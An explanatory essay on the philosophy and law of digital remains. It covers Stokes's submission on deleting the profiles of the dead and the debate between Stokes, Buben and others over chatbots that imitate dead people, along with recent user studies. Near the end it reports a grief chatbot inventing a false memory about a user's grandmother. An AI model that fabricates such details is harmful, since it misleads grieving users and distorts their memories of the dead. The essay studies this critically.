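In 2018 the New South Wales Law Reform Commission, which advises the state government, began an inquiry into who should have access to people's digital assets after they die or lose capacity. Stokes made two submissions. The second, *Access to Digital Assets upon Death or Incapacity*, responds to the Commission's consultation paper, which Mondaq's *Access to digital assets upon incapacity or death* dates to August 2018. It includes a case in which a dead adult's parents want to delete their child's social media profiles and the siblings want to keep them.

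He proposes that courts start from a presumption against deletion and then consider four things. Suppose a man of thirty-one has died without leaving instructions. His parents can't bear the messages that arrive every birthday, but his friends want the page kept.

- **Survival elsewhere.** If his photographs are also on a hard drive, less is lost by deleting them. But he chose what to put on the page and in what order, and the collection may have a value that its parts lack.
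- **Depth.** Ten years of jokes, videos and arguments in his own way of talking have a stronger claim than six holiday pictures.
- **Accessibility.** The court should ask who could see the page while he was alive, and whose privacy is at stake if it stays up.
- **Overwriting.** If the friends' messages will bury his posts, preserving the page may not preserve much of him.

On these facts, the friends should probably win. The parents' distress matters, but they can avoid looking at the page, whereas nobody can restore it once it is gone. A court could also compromise by freezing the page, which would stop the birthday messages but keep the son's own posts visible. If he had hidden some posts from his parents because they showed a boyfriend his parents had never met, Sipowicz's point about the different sides people show would also support the friends, since the parents knew only part of who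 he was. The case for keeping the page would be weaker if strangers were using it to harass his sister.

The case is harder if the dead man had asked for the page to be deleted. Stokes tells the Commission that such wishes should be followed as far as possible, unless a court finds good grounds to set them aside. In Deakin University's *Online artefacts of the dead should not be deleted* (2023), he adds that survivors who have to guess should go by what the dead would have wanted, not what suits the living. That is sensible, but it leaves the dead man's friends with very little, even if the page is all they have of him. Stokes also doesn't assign weights to the four considerations. He says only that they indicate what a court should think about, so two judges could apply them carefully to the same page and disagree.

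The rest of the submission is more practical. Stokes supports appointing a "digital executor" to make these decisions. Anyone who wanted to turn the data into an AI avatar would also need the executor's permission. He wants a broad legal definition of digital assets, closer to the Canadian model than to the American one. The American definition covers only records in which the dead person had a property right, so users who had signed their rights over to a platform might leave behind a profile that the law didn't cover.

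The Commission finished its report in December 2019. It recommended a new statute that would open a dead or incapacitated person's digital records to others in limited circumstances, according to barnoldlaw (2020), a legal blog. According to the consultation paper *A nationally consistent scheme for access to digital records upon death* (2022), Australia's attorneys-general set up a working group on a national approach in July 2020, and in November 2021 they made an access scheme one of their priorities for the following year. Such a scheme settles who may open the account, but Stokes had wanted the law to settle whether that person may then delete it.

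## Chatbots of the dead and the danger of replacement

Someone with access to a dead person's account can use its contents to build a chatbot that imitates them. After the tech entrepreneur Roman Mazurenko died suddenly in November 2015, his friend Eugenia Kuyda trained a neural network on thousands of their messages and a great deal of other Russian text, producing a chatbot that wrote the way he did. The philosophers Joel Krueger and Lucy Osler report in *Communing with the dead online* (2022) that his mother was grateful for it, while some of his friends had serious misgivings. Stokes shares these misgivings. After arguing at length in *Digital Souls* for preserving the profiles of the dead, he warns that "there are worse things than deletion", meaning chatbots like this one.

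Stokes and Buben call such a system an "interactive personality construct of the dead", or IPCD. Buben used the first part of the phrase in a conference paper, *Interactive personality constructs*, before the technology existed. He defends the full term in *Beyond grief* (2025) because he thinks the popular names all have serious shortcomings. "Griefbot" is a poor name for a program that a university might use to keep teaching a dead professor's courses.

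### Remembering and replacing

Stokes's case builds on a distinction between recollection and replacement, which Buben drew in 2015 and restates in *Digital Replacement of the Dead* (2025). Recollection keeps survivors aware of what they have lost, while replacement at least partly covers up the loss by giving the dead person's role to something else. Buben's example is remarriage. Hardly anyone objects to it now, but many people still find it distasteful when a widower starts dating too soon, because his eagerness suggests that he undervalues his wife. Letters, photographs and memorial profiles mostly help people recollect, but a chatbot can also take over some of what the dead person used to do, because it can answer.

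Suppose a woman's husband listened every evening as she told him about her day. After he dies, she builds a chatbot from his messages and tells it about her day instead. Stokes has two arguments against letting the bot take his place.

His first argument comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that nobody may treat another person merely as a means. If the living can wrong the dead, as Stokes has already argued, they can also wrong them by treating them this way. A widow who turns what her husband left behind into a device for feeling better uses him for her own ends, and so wrongs him. Buben reaches a similar conclusion through Martin Heidegger, who thought modern technology leads people to see everything as a stock of resources.

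Much depends on the word "merely", because a widow who rereads old love letters for comfort is also using them for her own ends, and Stokes doesn't object to that. So the wrong must be using the husband without also valuing him, and we can't tell from the software alone whether she does. Buben accepts this and says that it depends on how the user relates to the dead person. Krueger and Osler object instead that if using the bot counts as using the husband, then the bot must in some way be him, which seems to concede that it can replace him. But this doesn't follow, because a man who lines a shed with his dead friend's letters disrespects the friend, though nobody thinks the letters are the friend.

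Stokes's second argument rests on the idea that loving someone means valuing that individual, not only the things he does. A widow who lets a bot take over her husband's part in their conversations treats him as having been "a fungible good all along", as replaceable as a banknote. This implies that she never loved him, only "whoever or whatever turns up to fulfil certain roles" in her life. Replacing him therefore degrades the man he was when alive as well as the dead man.

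Stokes adds an analogy that he admits may be ill-advised. A memorial profile is like a taxidermied pet, while an avatar of the dead is like a new pet of the same breed that gets the old one's name. The analogy identifies the supposed wrong more precisely than the argument does. Families often get another dog, and a widower may hire an accountant to do the taxes his wife always did, without insulting the dead. But reusing the name seems wrong because it lets the family carry on as if nothing had happened.

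A widow who talks to a chatbot of her husband could deny that she treats him as exchangeable, because she wanted a chatbot with his turns of phrase and not just any sympathetic one. Stokes can answer that she still wants only his qualities, which a copy can have, just as a pet owner might insist on a replacement of the same breed. That is a good answer to a widow who is content with the copy. It doesn't apply to one who talks to the chatbot because it reminds her of her husband, since she is recollecting him rather than replacing him.

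### Why a convincing bot would not be survival

Stokes thinks a bot can't give people planning for their own deaths the survival they may hope for, however well it imitates them. In *Digital Souls* he describes such a bot as "a non-conscious piece of software" that runs a friend's old remarks through complex rules. It has no experience of its own, so it can't continue the self that people dread losing at death. Stokes also brings in the hard problem of consciousness, the question of why any physical process is accompanied by experience, which copying how a person talks does not solve.

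But if a Facebook profile can keep a dead man present as a person, though not as a self, it seems a bot could do the same when all his friends recognise him in it. Stokes's best answer may be that the man made the profile himself, whereas the bot produces sentences he never wrote. Gan (2026) is more hopeful. In *Digital survival with griefbots*, Gan proposes a theory on which survival comes in degrees and a bot might provide some of it, but acknowledges that the popular philosophical theories of survival rule this out.

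### Would anyone be fooled?

Nora Freya Lindemann, who has written two papers on the ethics of these systems, takes Stokes and Buben to fear that mourners will mistake the bot for the actual person. She finds this implausible and can't see how any bot could make her forget that her mother had died. But she argues in *The Ethics of ‘Deathbots’* (2022) that the bots can harm grieving people's well-being, and according to Buben she wants regulators to treat them as medical devices.

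Krueger and Osler agree that replacing the dead would be wrong, and they add a further reason, that grief is a chance to learn who one is without the person one has lost. But they doubt that most users want a replacement. A bot offers only "thin reciprocity". A widow can tell it about her day, but she knows it has had no day of its own to tell her about. She is also playing a kind of make-believe, much as people have always held imaginary conversations with the dead. Kuyda read the chats with Mazurenko's bot and found that people told him they loved him, or said things they had never had time to say. They seem to have wanted a place to say these things more than they wanted Mazurenko's replies. Krueger and Osler still worry that companies will profit by keeping people attached to their bots, which would push users towards replacement.

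Stokes replied in *Should we fear the deathbots?*, a short 2024 essay for a University of Helsinki research blog. He grants that the sceptics have evidence, including research that found the Israeli public resistant to such technology. (*AI ghosts are a 'tool of our age'* (Beauchemin, 2026) reports a similar result from Canada, where most people surveyed said they would not turn to a griefbot after losing a partner.) But he thinks new technology changes people's concepts. Teachers have noticed that many students born after about 1997 don't think of a computer file as being in a particular folder, so it makes no sense to ask them where they saved it. People don't believe that Siri is a real person, but that doesn't matter for the purposes they use it for. A generation that grows up with artificial agents may likewise stop distinguishing between the dead and their simulations. The real danger,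 Stokes concludes, is that "we will stop caring about the difference at all."

Lindemann's objection doesn't answer this version of the worry, since someone can know that her mother is dead and treat the fact as unimportant. But this worry is a prediction, and the comparison with Siri supports only part of it. Someone who wants a timer set doesn't care who sets it, but a daughter who wants her mother's forgiveness cares very much that it comes from her mother. Indifference is easier to imagine when people want something narrower from the dead, such as advice or a familiar joke.

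The new version also weakens the case for a remedy that Stokes tentatively suggested in *Digital Souls*, which was to program glitches into the bots to remind users that they are talking to a bot. A glitch might help a user who had lost track of this, but it would do little for one who knows it and doesn't mind.

### Buben's reply and his examples

Buben's 2025 paper argues that replacement has already begun. Buben thinks Lindemann attacks a straw man, because replacement, as he understands it, doesn't require anyone to forget that someone has died. It means using the digital remains of the dead, cynically or thoughtlessly, to fill a gap in one's life. His clearest example is the musician Laurie Anderson, who says she is "addicted" to a chatbot of her late husband, Lou Reed, and has used it for years to write in his style. Anderson insists that she doesn't think she is talking to him and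 finds three-quarters of the output idiotic, but the bot has still taken over his role as her collaborator.

Buben then argues against Krueger and Osler from their own examples. They describe how a partner might calm someone down after a colleague's unkind remark, and suggest that for some people a chatbot could fill this role. This is what Buben means by replacement. Krueger and Osler can still argue that the practice does mourners good, but not that the worry isn't urgent because nobody uses chatbots this way.

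Buben also thinks that they rely too much on the limits of the bots of 2022. In one experiment, researchers built a digital copy of the philosopher Daniel Dennett on GPT-3, a language model now many generations old. Philosophers, including Dennett experts, could tell its answers from the real ones more often than chance, but much less often than the researchers had expected. Other participants could not tell them apart. Buben also doubts that mourners know their own motives. He quotes someone who told the psychologist Elaine Kasket that writing to a dead man on Facebook came without "that immediate reminder that he's gone". A bot that answers is more likely to have this effect than a page that never does.

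Some uses of these chatbots have nothing to do with grief. Buben imagines a university that makes a bot from a dead professor's recorded lectures and keeps "her" on next year's timetable to save money. The bot conceals her absence, which hiring a successor would acknowledge. Her consent would help only up to a point because, as Buben remarks, someone who gives permission to be punched in the face may still be wronged by the punch.

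His other cases are real:

- In China, a man named Yang wanted an avatar of his dead uncle that could make video calls, so that his frail grandmother would not learn that her son had died.
- A grieving mother met a virtual-reality version of her dead daughter and shared a small birthday celebration with her. Buben's concern is that such parties could become a habit.
- The entrepreneur Justin Harrison, who wants to eradicate grief, talks to a bot of his mother and isn't sure that a sufficiently advanced one would differ meaningfully from her.

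Buben says these examples don't show how common replacement is. They also don't all show the same wrong. Harrison's attitude closely matches the one Stokes describes in his second argument. In Yang's family, the obvious victim is the grandmother, who is being lied to. Anderson may value Reed as much as ever, since imitating a dead artist's style can be a tribute. So filling a role doesn't always mean disrespecting the person who used to fill it. Buben leaves some room for this by treating the reasons against replacement as pro tanto, so the acute need of someone newly bereaved may outweigh them for a while, though less and less as time passes.

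### Feeling that a dead person is near

In *Sensing presence*, Stokes (2025) considers whether a chatbot could make a dead person feel present at all, drawing on what psychologists call bereavement hallucinations. According to the philosopher Matthew Ratcliffe (2020), bereaved people may see or hear the dead or feel their touch, but most often they only vaguely sense that the person is there. Such experiences are common. The University of Auckland's *Sensing the dead* (2025) cites a 1971 study by the psychiatrist William Dewi Rees, in which almost 40 per cent of 293 widowed people in Wales said they had sensed their spouse after the death. *A longitudinal study of sensory and quasi sensory experiences following bereavement* gives a range of 42 to 82 per cent.

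If the bereaved can feel someone's presence without seeing or hearing anything, a lifelike face and voice can't be essential to it. Stokes argues that the feeling depends on possibilities for interaction that the dead person's characteristic way of being seems to open up. When an old friend is in the room, some jokes become worth making and some complaints will get a raised eyebrow, and we are ready for this before anybody speaks. Another friend would open up different possibilities. When a widow senses her husband in the kitchen, the possibilities his presence used to bring feel open again, and she feels this in her body as much as in her thoughts. Ratcliffe had proposed a similar account, in which experiencing "significant and salient possibilities" can amount to the sense of relating to a particular individual.

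To make the husband feel present, a bot would then need to respond so much like him that the old possibilities seemed open again, but it would not need a body or a mind. Stokes sees no apparent impediment to a bot responding this way. This removes an objection but does not show that any bot has produced the feeling. One could still doubt that typed messages are enough for a feeling that Stokes himself calls embodied.

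A widow can feel her dead husband's presence without replacing him, and go on mourning him. Many of the people the University of Auckland describes found that such experiences became rarer, even when they wanted them to continue. A bot is available whenever she picks up her phone, so it could prolong a feeling that would otherwise have faded. This would make replacement easier, but she would still have to let the bot take his place. Anderson's case suggests that replacement doesn't require a strong sense of presence either. Stokes and his collaborator Buben seem to disagree on this point. Stokes wrote in 2024 that their worries assume people can experience bots as being the dead, whereas Buben thinks that what users are aware of is not the crucial issue.

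### What users reported in 2026

*Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 16 people aged 22 to 50 who had lost a relative or friend and were willing to talk to an AI version of that person. Each participant described the dead person and then had two text conversations of about twenty minutes each, in random order. In one, the system wrote as the dead person, and in the other it wrote about them in the third person. Behind the scenes, a researcher passed the messages to GPT-4 and lightly edited its answers, so each reply took a minute or more. The team then interviewed the participants and looked for common themes in the interviews and chat logs.

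Even this slow exchange produced something like the presence Stokes describes. One man said of the first-person version that "it felt like I was actually talking with my grandpa". Several participants also began addressing the third-person version as "grandma" or "grandpa", though it had told them it was only speaking about their relative. Participants cared more about tone than facts, and one man found the conversation ruined by a single greeting his stepfather would never have used. This fits Stokes's idea that presence depends on a characteristic way of being.

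The study also supports Krueger and Osler. One participant said she didn't see the chatbot as a person but still called it "you", which sounds a lot like make-believe. Many worried about coming to depend on such a system, though more often for other people than for themselves. Everyone knew the system was a simulation and used it in only one session, so the results can't show whether people let bots replace the dead over months or years. The participants also weren't typical members of the public. In *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* (2026), another interview study, one participant dismissed a resurrected relative as "just a collection of data". People may feel differently once they have tried such a system, but those who agree to try it are probably more open to the idea to begin with.

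Helena Ward, a philosopher at Oxford, has raised the problem that chatbots of the dead can distort memories of the people they simulate, which the contrast between recollection and replacement doesn't cover. Her paper "Conversational AIs and Mnemonic Distortion", published on 3 November 2026, adopts the term IPCD. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) connects the paper with a study at Fudan University in Shanghai of 26 people who had talked to simulations of their dead for at least a month. One woman showed a bot of her grandmother an old photograph. The bot replied that it had been windy that day and that the woman had refused to wear her scarf and had wrapped it round her grandmother's neck instead. The woman couldn't tell whether she had forgotten this or the bot had made it up.

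She was trying to remember her grandmother, not replace her, and Stokes and Buben consider that use safe. If users care more about tone than facts, as Manning and colleagues found, they may not notice a false memory that sounds right. Stokes's case against replacement would then also need an argument about accuracy, because a bot can damage the remembrance he wants to protect.

### The research project

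Stokes and Buben are pursuing these questions with their shared research grant, which runs until the end of 2026. According to Deakin University's *Digital Death and Immortality*, the team wants to develop an ethical approach to managing digital remains, and is asking whether, and under what conditions, people have a right to reanimate the dead. The team also promises guidance on the ethical use of the technology and recommendations for regulating the reuse of digital remains.

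In 2024 Buben, Stokes and T. Neil submitted "Protecting the Dead in the AI Era" to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which was consulting on mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. Such rules could bind the companies that make the bots, whereas Stokes addresses most of his argument to the mourners who use them. The project's list of publications and submissions has four other entries, including the essay on deathbots, "Sensing presence" and a piece on cryonics, but it doesn't include the promised guidance. But the list is incomplete, because it also omits Buben's paper on replacement, which the same grant helped to fund.
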